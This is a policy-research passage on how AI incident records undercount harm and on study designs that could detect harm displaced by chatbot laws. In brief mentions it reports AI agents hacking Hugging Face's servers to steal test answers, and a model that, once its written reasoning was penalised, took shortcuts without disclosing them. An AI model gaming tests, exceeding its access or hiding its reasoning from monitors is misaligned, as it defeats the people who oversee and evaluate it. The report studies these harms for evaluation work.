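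## What AI incident records show and what they miss

Evaluators of the chip controls count chips because they cannot measure the harm. Incident records exist for other AI harms, such as scams, chatbot failures and car crashes, and an evaluator of an AI rule will probably look at those records first.

### Who keeps the records

People submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to identify AI harms in news coverage. By mid-2026, the database held 1,460 incidents, while the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm.

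*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of that gap to the way the two records work. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count a story that resurfaces a week later as a second incident. It also includes trend pieces that describe no particular event. The database depends on a few enthusiasts, and 123 named contributors made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

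The number of incidents a researcher finds can depend heavily on which record they use. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children. After they removed duplicates, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository, and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

AI companies publish their own figures on misuse, such as how many accounts they banned. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, points out that a company that spends more on detection will find more misuse. The figures also mix harm that happened with harm the company prevented, and a single decision can dominate them. When OpenAI dropped a feature for making shared links discoverable, it removed the links in bulk. Those removals would have made up over 80% of the actions it took on its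 own initiative in 2024 if the report had not excluded them.

### Reports required by law

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) sets out the law's definition, which has four categories. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. Neither law requires the state to publish the reports.

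California's definition of a reportable incident left out one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026, in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026, Mission Local) quotes a state official who told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If California widens the definition, the number of reports will rise even if the number of incidents does not.

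The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must report to national authorities under Article 73, a duty that formally began on 2 August 2026. But amendments passed in July postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, Article 73 applies to very little, so a lack of reports would not show a lack of incidents.

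### From a harm to a record

Mengesha and colleagues divide the path into a public database into six stages. Suppose a fraudster clones a young man's voice and talks his grandmother out of her savings. For the case to be counted:

1. She has to discover that someone has cheated her.
2. Someone has to recognise the voice as AI and not a good impression.
3. A record, such as a saved voicemail or a police report, has to exist and survive.
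4. The record has to reach a person who will report it, such as a journalist.
5. The database has to pick up the article.
6. The case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Losses multiply across the six stages. If half of the cases that reach each stage get through it, one in 64 reaches the database, or 1.6%. If 60% get through each stage, 4.7% reach it. A slightly more attentive public could therefore triple the count even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

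Some harms are much more likely than others to appear in incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to record a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States, but to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The discrimination in Paz's example, which continues after a firm splits its hiring system into unregulated parts, would be just as easy to miss.

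### Three numbers in one count

A count of incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate

Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot in a year. One in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and one in 50 of those reaches a database, so the database records 20 incidents. The next year use doubles, the failure rate halves, and journalists take more interest, so three in 50 failures reach the database. The recorded count triples to 60, although there were 1,000 failures in both years.

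Dividing incident counts by usage removes only one of the three factors behind them. The result still depends on harm per use and the reporting rate, and a fall in either would lower it. Trout and colleagues combined incident reports, lawsuits and company figures into an index, which rose 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025. Their index of AI use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They take this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable, but they also suspect that under-reporting is growing, which would contribute to the same fall. In their only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. That is a much smaller improvement, though better detection at OpenAI may have hidden some of it.

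### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate harm and exposure separately. In their main example, they looked at how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users seek support for them.

The public databases were little help. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model that read those 12 entries estimated the number of harmful conversations at between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that estimate came from two entries that described whole groups of users or chatbots.

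Mengesha and colleagues instead built an estimate from company data. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers estimated how many Americans have such conversations by applying that percentage to the estimated number who use any chatbot. OpenAI had also published test results on how often its models responded badly to these conversations. From those results, the researchers estimated a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after a new model came out, and 8% from October.

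| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Harmful responses rose, but conversations rose faster, so the harm per conversation fell by almost half. (The paper writes the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives nearly the right answer.)

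The 2024 figures imply that chatbots failed in 60% of conversations about suicide, because Mengesha and colleagues applied that failure rate to every such conversation that year. OpenAI had measured the rate on conversations it chose for being "challenging", and chatbots presumably fail less often in ordinary ones, so the 2.4 million is probably much too high. The downward trend in harm per conversation may still be right if failures in ordinary conversations fell in about the same proportion as in challenging ones.

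The yearly totals also don't show that harm began to fall during 2025. If the number of these conversations grew in a straight line that year, from about 450,000 in January to 1.6 million in December, harmful responses fell from about 640,000 in July to 125,000 in December. The table still shows 2025 as worse than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

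The estimate's main weakness for measuring displacement is that it applies ChatGPT's failure rate to every chatbot. If a distressed teenager finds the new ChatGPT less indulgent and moves to a companion app, where the chatbot plays a character and tends to agree with its user, the estimate would count that teenager's conversations as safer.

### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues sort each harm into one of four trajectories, according to whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling.

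| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: monitor closely |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue the current strategy |

The chatbot example is labelled "mitigating", even though the estimated number of harmful responses rose by two thirds. The label describes whether the risk per use rose or fell, so a reader also needs the total number of harmful responses.

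To allow for uncertainty, a computer draws random values around each estimate many times and classifies each draw. For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues assumed the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. After an adjustment for how certain the direction of each trend is, the result was 59% mitigating, 10% escalating and 32% unclassifiable. These percentages are rough because the error factors are rough judgments.

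Two of their other examples could not be classified because the harm was deliberate. One was the number of large financial firms that suffered data breaches from AI-enabled attacks. The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of breaches, recorded 117 at financial firms with 1,000 or more employees in the year to October 2024, and 50 in the following year. Over the same period, recorded breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and for most of them the size of the firm was unknown. The apparent fall at large firms may only reflect changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and a measure of exposure would have to count failed attacks, which victims rarely disclose and may never notice.

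The other asked how many Americans lost money to investment scams that used deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The 2025 report was the first with a section on AI. About 4,400 of that year's investment complaints mentioned AI, and there is no matching figure for 2024. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a public agency or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer group. Nobody knows how many scam messages people receive. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses but declined to classify the trend.

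### Crashes per mile

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls self-driving cars the one AI field that largely avoids this problem. Operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the miles they drive are a natural measure of exposure. By contrast, nobody counts how many deepfakes people make or how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

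Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The distance driven grew from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. A full account would also subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The mileage is less certain than Santoro implies. An industry association publishes totals at irregular dates, so for 2025 Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator. They averaged two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate is about 4.4 crashes per million miles with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher.

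The crash count also has a break in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring operators to report minor collisions with less than $1,000 of property damage. If a third of crashes fall below that threshold and crashes were spread evenly over the year, there would have been about 1,225 reports in 2025 under the old rule instead of 1,021, a rate of 6.6 per million miles. If the true mileage was also at the low end, the rate would have been 8.9, hardly better than in 2024. An evaluator could avoid the break by counting only crashes that operators had to report under both versions of the order, such as those in which an airbag went off.

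### What displacement does to the records

A rule can change both the amount of harm and the share of it that gets recorded. In an invented example, an image service detects and reports 40% of its customers' misuse, while nobody monitors people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. A new rule makes the service refuse more requests, which stops 400 cases of misuse there, but 320 of them move to downloaded models. If the rule also requires the service to report misuse, the service looks harder and detects 70% of its customers' misuse.

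| Cases of misuse in a year | Before the rule | After the rule | After the rule, with a reporting duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the monitored service | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| On downloaded models | 200 | 520 | 520 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Reported by the service | 400 | 240 | 420 |

Total misuse fell by 7% under both versions of the rule, but the misuse reported by the service fell by 40% without the reporting duty and rose by 5% with it. Comparing the service with an unregulated rival would not help, because the reporting duty would raise the count only at the service.

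The trajectory scheme can make the displacement look like success. Suppose customers made 100,000 images on the service before the rule and 90,000 after it. Exposure fell, and misuse per image also fell, from 1% to 0.67%, because misusers were more likely than other customers to leave. The service's trajectory is therefore "receding", and Mengesha and colleagues suggest that measures that came before such a trajectory may be worth extending. An evaluator could avoid this mistake by assessing all image generators together, but nobody knows how many images people make with downloaded models, and there is no web traffic to estimate it from, as there is for illegal gambling.

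The EU's newest ban on AI tools may soon provide an example of harm moving to where it is less likely to be recorded. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited systems designed to make sexual deepfakes, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, says that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a website, could track misuse and give people a way to report it. When someone gets round the safeguards, the corrective measures a provider must take depend on how it released the system, for instance as open source. The ban will therefore probably produce more information about misuse on websites than about misuse of downloadable models, which are an obvious alternative for people who lose access to a website.

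Company reports on hackers have the same gap. Anthropic's safeguards team confirmed 793 malicious actors on its services between March 2025 and February 2026, but it cannot count those who used a model running on their own machines. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in attacks that paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). A provider may catch an attacker who uses a resold account, because that activity still passes through its systems, but it cannot see one who runs an open model privately. The reported rise is good evidence that attackers misuse open models, but weaker evidence of displacement, because some of these attackers may never have used a monitored service.

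Harm can also disappear from incident records while continuing in the same place. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public databases usually leave out an agent's written reasoning, which can reveal why it misbehaved, and want developers to give investigators access to it. But a rule that punished what agents write could make that evidence unreliable. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which an accidental penalty on the model's written reasoning cut openly discussed shortcuts by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

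## Study designs that could detect displaced AI harm

To detect displaced AI harm, an evaluator needs to estimate what would have happened without the rule and to know how much harm goes unrecorded, both on the services the rule covers and on those people may switch to. American state laws on companion chatbots are a good running example because twelve states have passed one, the laws start at different times, and a teenager who dislikes a restricted chatbot can install another within minutes.

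### The companion-chatbot laws

A companion chatbot is an AI program that talks like a person and can keep up a relationship with its user over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of these chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI if the users might reasonably think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

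California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists New York and Hawaii as the other states with laws in force by September 2026, and nine more whose laws start in 2027. All twelve laws require disclosure and a suicide-prevention procedure, and all but New York's and Rhode Island's add duties toward minors.

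California has already replaced part of its law with Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025 after what the California Senate's *A Victory for Children* calls "coaching by ChatGPT". From 1 July 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must by default limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and switch off push notifications and most of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) points out that operators must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child, whereas most states' duties apply only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

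Judging from the law's text, harm could move to several places. The two-hour limit covers all the chatbots under one operator's control, so a child who reaches it can spend a third hour on another company's app. A 16-year-old can try to pass as an adult. The law also exempts some video-game characters and voice assistants, and it will be hard to enforce against a small foreign app or a model that someone runs at home.

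The reports that SB 243 requires will not show whether harm was displaced. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures, and the law bars them from including anything else. The first reports will cover 2026, when the law was already in force, so there will be no earlier count to compare them with. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that operators got better at noticing it.

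### States that start at different times

The most obvious design is a staggered difference-in-differences, like the one researchers used for the pornography laws. It would compare the change in harm among teenagers in each state around the date its law took effect with the change in states that had no law yet. Besides parallel trends, it assumes that companies did not react early and that the law did not affect the comparison states.

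The evaluator also has to choose what to compare. A Californian teenager who gives up a restricted chatbot switches to another app without leaving the state. If the evaluator compares restricted apps with unrestricted ones, each displaced case counts twice in the law's favour, as in the three-state example. If the evaluator instead counts harm from every chatbot among a state's residents, the total includes both the restricted apps and most of the apps people switch to, so the estimate is close to the net effect. Separately counting harm from the restricted apps alone would give the direct effect.

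Counting harm by state can understate a law's effect when companies make one product for the whole country. Suppose an operator introduces California's safeguards everywhere, and harm falls by 30% in California and by 20% in the other states, where fewer apps comply. Comparing the states would give an effect of 10 percentage points, although the law reduced harm by 30% in California and 20% elsewhere. An evaluator can check whether safeguards have spread by opening test accounts in several states and recording which safeguards appear in each, and when.

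Butts describes a two-step method for laws that take effect on different dates, which works once the evaluator knows which states a law has affected. The first step estimates each state's usual level of harm and the national level in each period, using only observations that no law has reached, directly or indirectly. The second step subtracts those levels from all the data and relates the remainder to the law and to the spillovers. Excluding too few states from the first step leaves some bias, and excluding too many makes the estimate noisy.

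Comparison states unaffected by chatbot laws may soon be scarce. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and a company that expects a dozen laws may well change its product before most of them take effect. The main duties in Adam's Law begin on 1 July 2027, which is also the start date that AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) gives for Nebraska's law and ungovr gives for Idaho's. Arizona may be a useful comparison because its legislature passed a similar bill that the governor vetoed, as MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports. A state that nearly adopted a law probably resembles the adopters more than a state that never considered one does.

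Researchers could also compare states whose laws cover different kinds of chatbots. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only bots that can sustain a relationship. If the narrower laws push teenagers from companion apps to ordinary chatbots, harm from ordinary chatbots should rise more in the states with those laws. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too, which would make the comparison less clear there.

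Even a sound estimate of a law's effect in one state may not predict the effect of a national law. Lee, Hettinger and Mitra (2023), in *Policy effect evaluation under counterfactual neighborhood interventions in the presence of spillover*, studied Philadelphia's 2017 tax on sweetened drinks. Sales fell in the city compared with Baltimore but rose in the untaxed surrounding counties. They asked how much the city's sales would have fallen if the counties had also taxed drinks. The simplest version of their method assumes that every sale that had crossed the border would return to the city. Under that assumption, the regulated state's fall of 30 cases in the three-state example would shrink to 10 if its neighbour adopted the same rule.

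That assumption is more reasonable for drinks than for chatbots. A teenager with no unrestricted app to go to would encounter the safeguards, so some of the displaced harm might not happen. But a national law wouldn't reach a model on a home computer, and harm that had moved there would stay there.

### Counterfactuals without a clean comparison

In a synthetic control for California, the donors (the states combined to form the comparison) must be unaffected by California's law. Excluding California's neighbours helps little when the law's effects spread through a company's software. Better donors are states where test accounts show that the main apps did not change. If the apps changed everywhere, no state is a suitable donor.

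Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, propose using forecasts to estimate a rule's effects. The evaluator fits a model to each place's history before the rule, projects it forward and treats the gap between the projection and the outcome as the effect. This works even if the rule affected every place. The evaluator can add up the gaps to get the total effect without knowing how the harm spread.

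The approach was tested on police protection in Buenos Aires. After the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre, officers guarded particular blocks, which might have deterred car theft on nearby blocks or displaced it to them. Comparing near and distant blocks requires a guess about how far thieves moved. Forecasting thefts for each block from its past avoids that guess, but it assumes that the past predicts the future, which Celli and colleagues consider hard to justify for long-term effects.

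The assumption that earlier trends would have continued without the law is already shaky for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly American users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Their estimated failure rate for conversations about suicide fell from 60% to 8% between July and October 2025, as OpenAI changed its models. Someone who had forecast harm from the data to July would have credited that improvement to any law that took effect in August. SB 243 took effect three months after the last of these changes. Some companies may also have acted because they expected regulation. The improvement would then be partly an effect of regulation, which a study starting on 1 January 2026 would miss.

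A forecast of all emergency visits for self-harm among teenagers would probably be more stable, and it would include harm from every chatbot. But chatbots are involved in an unknown, probably small, fraction of those visits, so even a large change in that fraction could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in total visits.

### Places that used the service most

When a change reaches every state at once, an evaluator can compare states by how much people there had used the restricted service, as the OxyContin researchers did with states' earlier misuse of the drug. This design would suit a safeguard for teenagers that an app's operator introduces nationwide. If the safeguard prevents harm, total harm among teenagers should fall most in the states where they had used the app most. If teenagers only switch to other apps, total harm should change by about the same amount in every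 state.

The design assumes that high-use and low-use states would have followed parallel trends without the regulation. That assumption would fail if, for instance, teenagers used AI companions most in states where counselling was scarce and those states were hiring more counsellors.

It also needs a good measure of earlier use in each state. A national survey in spring 2025, cited by Mengesha and colleagues, found that 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions and that 12% used them for emotional support. If a survey reached only 100 teenagers in each state, the state figures would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the true figures also had a standard deviation of 5 points across states, half of the variance in the survey's state figures would be sampling error, and the estimated effect would shrink to about half its true size. With 400 teenagers per state,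 it would shrink by only a fifth.

### Minors, adults and the triple difference

Most of the state laws give extra protection only to minors, so adults in the same state can serve as another comparison group. A triple difference subtracts the change among adults from the change among minors in a state with a law, then subtracts the same difference for a state without one. This design allows the gap between minors and adults to change over time, as long as it would have changed equally in both states without the law.

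The design fails if the law also affects the adults. De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026), in *Three's a crowd*, proved how far off it would be:

triple-difference estimate = effect on the target group − spillover onto the comparison group in the same place

This is Butts's formula with adults in the place of neighbouring states, so displacement again makes the law look better than it is.

Suppose some Californian teenagers respond to a law by registering as young adults, and that the teenage and young-adult groups each begin with 100 cases of harm.

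| Change in cases | California | State without a law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered as under 18 | −20 | +10 |
| Registered as 18 to 20 | +15 | +5 |
| Over 40 | +5 | +5 |

The triple difference, which compares minors with young adults, is (−20 − 15) − (10 − 5) = −40. Without the law, cases among minors would have risen by 10. They fell by 20 instead, so the direct effect is −30. Ten of those 30 cases moved to the young adults, so the net effect is −20, half the triple-difference estimate.

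Some researchers estimate the spillover from the same calculation by comparing adults across the two states, which here gives 15 − 5 = 10. De Nicolò and colleagues show that this estimate is valid only if the two adult groups were on parallel trends, and people often choose a triple difference because they doubt such trends.

A "double-triple difference" accounts for spillovers by splitting the comparison group into people the law might affect indirectly and people it cannot affect. With the over-40s as the unaffected group, the estimated effect on minors is (−20 − 5) − (10 − 5) = −30 and the estimated spillover onto young adults is (15 − 5) − (5 − 5) = +10. Both estimates are correct.

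In 1,000 simulations, a policy had a true effect of 0.20, and a spillover of the same size and direction reached half of the comparison group. The ordinary triple difference estimated only about half of the effect on average, and its 95% range contained the true value in fewer than one run in ten. The new version of the triple difference was almost exactly right. When smaller spillovers in the opposite direction also reached the region without the policy, it was off by about a quarter.

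De Nicolò and colleagues also applied the method to tax incentives around the ports of Campania in southern Italy. They used Sicily, which set up its own tax-incentive zone later, as the comparison region. An evaluator could similarly use a state whose chatbot law has passed but not yet taken effect. They estimate that the incentives raised employment by about 6.8% at eligible firms and by 3.8% in connected industries that were not eligible. The ordinary triple difference gave a smaller estimate for the eligible firms.

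Both versions could fail when applied to Adam's Law. An operator that prefers not to check ages may give all its users the children's protections, and the law would then affect every adult on that service. If an app runs on the same terms in every state, the spillover would also reach the comparison state.

### Following users and testing the apps

A panel that follows the same people before and after a law can show where they go instead, as device records did for the pornography laws. For Adam's Law, a panel could test whether the two-hour limit reduces children's use or spreads it over several apps. If average daily time on one operator's apps fell from three hours to two, while time on all other chatbots rose from 30 minutes to 66, then 36 of the 60 minutes would have been displaced, a share of 0.6.

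A device-monitoring panel is representative only if people who agree to be monitored behave like everyone else. Children would need a parent's permission, and those whose parents install monitoring software are probably not the ones most likely to get around a limit. A child could also use an old phone that the panel doesn't monitor.

A panel would measure app use much better than harm. At the rate OpenAI reported, about 15 of 10,000 panel members would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which is too few to compare apps.

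Evaluators could estimate the share of conversations each app handles badly by running the same scripted conversations on every app before and after the law. In an invented example, a restricted app hosts 1,000 conversations about self-harm a month and handles 10% of them badly. After the law, it hosts 700 and handles 5% badly, so badly handled conversations fall from 100 to 35. Of the 300 conversations it lost, 180 moved to an app that handles 20% badly, which adds 36 badly handled ones. The net fall is 29, and the displaced share of the restricted app's reduction is 36 ÷ 65, or 0.55. The calculation uses no incident reports, so a change in reporting can't distort it.

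The test scripts would have to resemble real use. Some of the best-known deaths followed thousands of messages, and Mengesha and colleagues note that models differ in how much they deteriorate over a long conversation. A ten-message test could therefore rate an unsafe app as safe. Operators might also train their models to do well on a published script, so testers should keep some conversations secret and change them often, while repeating enough to allow comparison.

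### Matching two databases

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases nobody recorded. Biologists use it to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. With incident databases, being listed in one serves as the mark:

estimated total = cases in A × cases in B ÷ cases in both

If database A lists 60 incidents, B lists 40, and 12 appear in both, then B includes 12 of A's 60, or 20%. If B also includes 20% of all incidents, the total would be 200. The two databases list 88 different incidents between them, so 112 would be missing from both.

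The method assumes that both databases cover the same kind of incident over the same period and that the evaluator can recognise the same case in each. If the evaluator misses four of the 12 matches because one article withheld a name, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 300. The method also assumes that appearing in one database does not make a case more likely to appear in the other.

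Public AI databases violate that last assumption, because both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor rely on the news. Suppose there are 1,000 real cases, newspapers report 100 of them, and the databases independently pick up 60 and 40 of those. About 24 will appear in both, so the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100, which is the number of cases newspapers reported and leaves out the other 900.

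There are also very few cases to match. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found only six individual cases in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD monitor. A variant of the formula for small numbers, (6 + 1) × (3 + 1) ÷ (overlap + 1) − 1, gives a total of 27 if no case appears in both databases, 13 if one does and 6 if all three OECD cases do, so a single doubtful match could halve the estimate.

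Two sources with different origins would work better, such as families' complaints and hospital records that mention a chatbot. Adam's Law requires operators to accept incident reports from July 2027 and the Attorney General to take complaints by January 2028. But a parent who complains to one may well complain to the other, so the two lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

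### Clustering under a threshold

Some AI laws apply only above a size threshold, which gives companies a reason to stay just below it. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it imposes its strictest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Adam's Law exempts operators with revenue below $500 million from its audits until 2032.

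Economists look for this kind of avoidance in tax data by checking whether incomes bunch just below a threshold. The same test would compare the number of models just below 10^26 operations with the number just above, before and after the law. It assumes that the counts would otherwise change smoothly across the threshold. Suppose that before the law, 30 models a year used between half the threshold and the threshold, and 20 used between the threshold and twice the threshold. If the counts after the law were 40 and 10, about ten models a year would seem to have moved below the threshold.

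Better training methods could also bring models below the law's computation threshold. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations one year would take 10^26 the next and about 3 × 10^25 the year after. The law would stop covering that level of capability even if no developer had tried to avoid the law.

Efficiency gains should lower the training compute of every model, so models from higher up refill the range just above the legal threshold, whereas avoidance should leave a gap there while larger models remain. The evaluator can also test for a cluster at a level with no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10^25 FLOP, where only efficiency gains or chance could produce one.

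Too few developers train models near 10^26 operations to produce a smooth distribution. Outsiders must also estimate the computation used, and an overestimate could put a model above the threshold when it is below it. With so few companies, it would be more informative to ask each one why it stopped where it did and compare the answer with its earlier training plans.

Harm from an efficient model below the threshold is not displaced harm, since the model would have existed without the law. A regulator should still care that the law no longer covers the model.

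Revenue is easier to measure, but companies may avoid the threshold without clustering just below it. The audit exemption in Adam's Law depends on the revenue of the "operator", and the law does not specify whether that includes a parent company. An evaluator should therefore check whether large companies move their companion chatbots into small subsidiaries. The exemption also leaves the smaller apps that children might switch to without a required audit until 2032.

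### A worked example

In an invented example, a state requires a large chatbot service to add safeguards and make harm easier to report. Reports about that service rise from 40 to 48 a year, while reports about an app the law doesn't cover rise from 10 to 15.

Reports rose at both services, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the law failed, because reporting also became easier. Suppose this doubled the share of cases that people report about the regulated service, from 10% to 20%. Dividing each service's reports by its reporting rate gives the number of harmful cases.

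| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulated service, reports | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Regulated service, harm | 400 | 240 | −160 |
| Unregulated app, reports | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Unregulated app, harm if people report 5% | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Unregulated app, harm if people report 2% | 500 | 750 | +250 |

If people report 5% of the harm on the unregulated app, the five extra reports represent 100 cases. The displaced share is then 100 ÷ 160, or about 0.63, and the law has reduced harm by 60 cases. If they report 2%, the displaced share is 1.56 and the law has increased harm by 90 cases. The law has no net effect if the five extra reports represent 160 cases, a reporting rate of 5 ÷ 160, or about 3.1%. To tell whether the law reduced harm overall, the evaluator only needs to know whether the reporting rate is above or below 3.1%.

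A difference-in-differences on estimated harm would give −160 − 100 = −260 at the 5% rate, more than four times the net fall. The app cannot serve as the comparison because the harm moved there.

The break-even rate depends on the reporting rate at the regulated service. If the new reporting system raised the service's rate to 15% instead of 20%, harm there fell only to 320, and the law reduced total harm only if the app's reporting rate was above 6.25%. Publicity about the law may also have raised the app's reporting rate. If it rose from 5% to 7.5%, harm on the app stayed at 200 and none was displaced there.

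The example also assumes that harm would have stayed level without the law. If growing use would have raised it by 20% on both services, there would have been 480 cases on the regulated service and 240 on the app. At the 5% rate, the law would then have prevented 240 cases on the service and added 60 on the app, so the displaced share would be 0.25.

Capture-recapture is least helpful when the lists catch few of the cases, which is when the evaluator most needs it. If the app has 300 cases and two independent lists each catch 5%, each list holds 15 cases and the expected overlap is less than one. Scripted tests and a panel are more promising because they could show directly whether harm at the app rose by more than 160 cases.

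### How many incidents a study needs

An evaluator who knew every reporting rate would still have to rule out chance. Suppose incidents occur independently, the evaluator compares one year with the next, and the reporting rate stays constant. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of recorded incidents needed in the first year is roughly:

incidents needed = 7.84 × (2 − fall) ÷ fall²

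The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the margin for the significance level and 0.84 is the margin for the 80% chance. For a fall of 30%, the formula gives 7.84 × 1.7 ÷ 0.09, or about 150.

| Fall to detect | Incidents needed in the first year |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 47 |
| 30% | 148 |
| 20% | 353 |
| 10% | 1,490 |

A study of 40 incidents would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a 30% fall. If the six individual cases in the AI Incident Database for 2025 were typical of a year, collecting 150 would take 25 years.

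Most real studies would need more incidents. Adding a comparison state of the same size, where nothing changes, raises the number needed to detect a 30% fall to about 320 in each state, because chance affects the comparison state's counts too. Incidents also come in clusters, for instance when one lawsuit leads several families to come forward. If clustering triples the variance of the counts, a simple before-and-after study needs about 450 incidents to detect the same fall.

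Net effects are even harder to detect. At the 5% reporting rate in the invented example, total harm falls from 600 to 540, or 10%. Even if people reported harm at the same rate on both services, detecting that drop would take about 1,500 recorded incidents across the two. The example has 50. The app's rise from 10 reports to 15 could easily be chance, since two counts with the same true average of 12.5 would differ by at least five in more than a third of cases.

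### What to collect before a law starts

The main duties in Adam's Law begin on 1 July 2027, so evaluators in California have about seven months from early December 2026 to collect a baseline. They should start with app use, which is common enough to measure. A survey should ask teenagers about each app by name, including small ones and models run at home, and cover at least one state without such a law. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% in the share who use unregulated apps would take about 1,800 teenagers in each wave.

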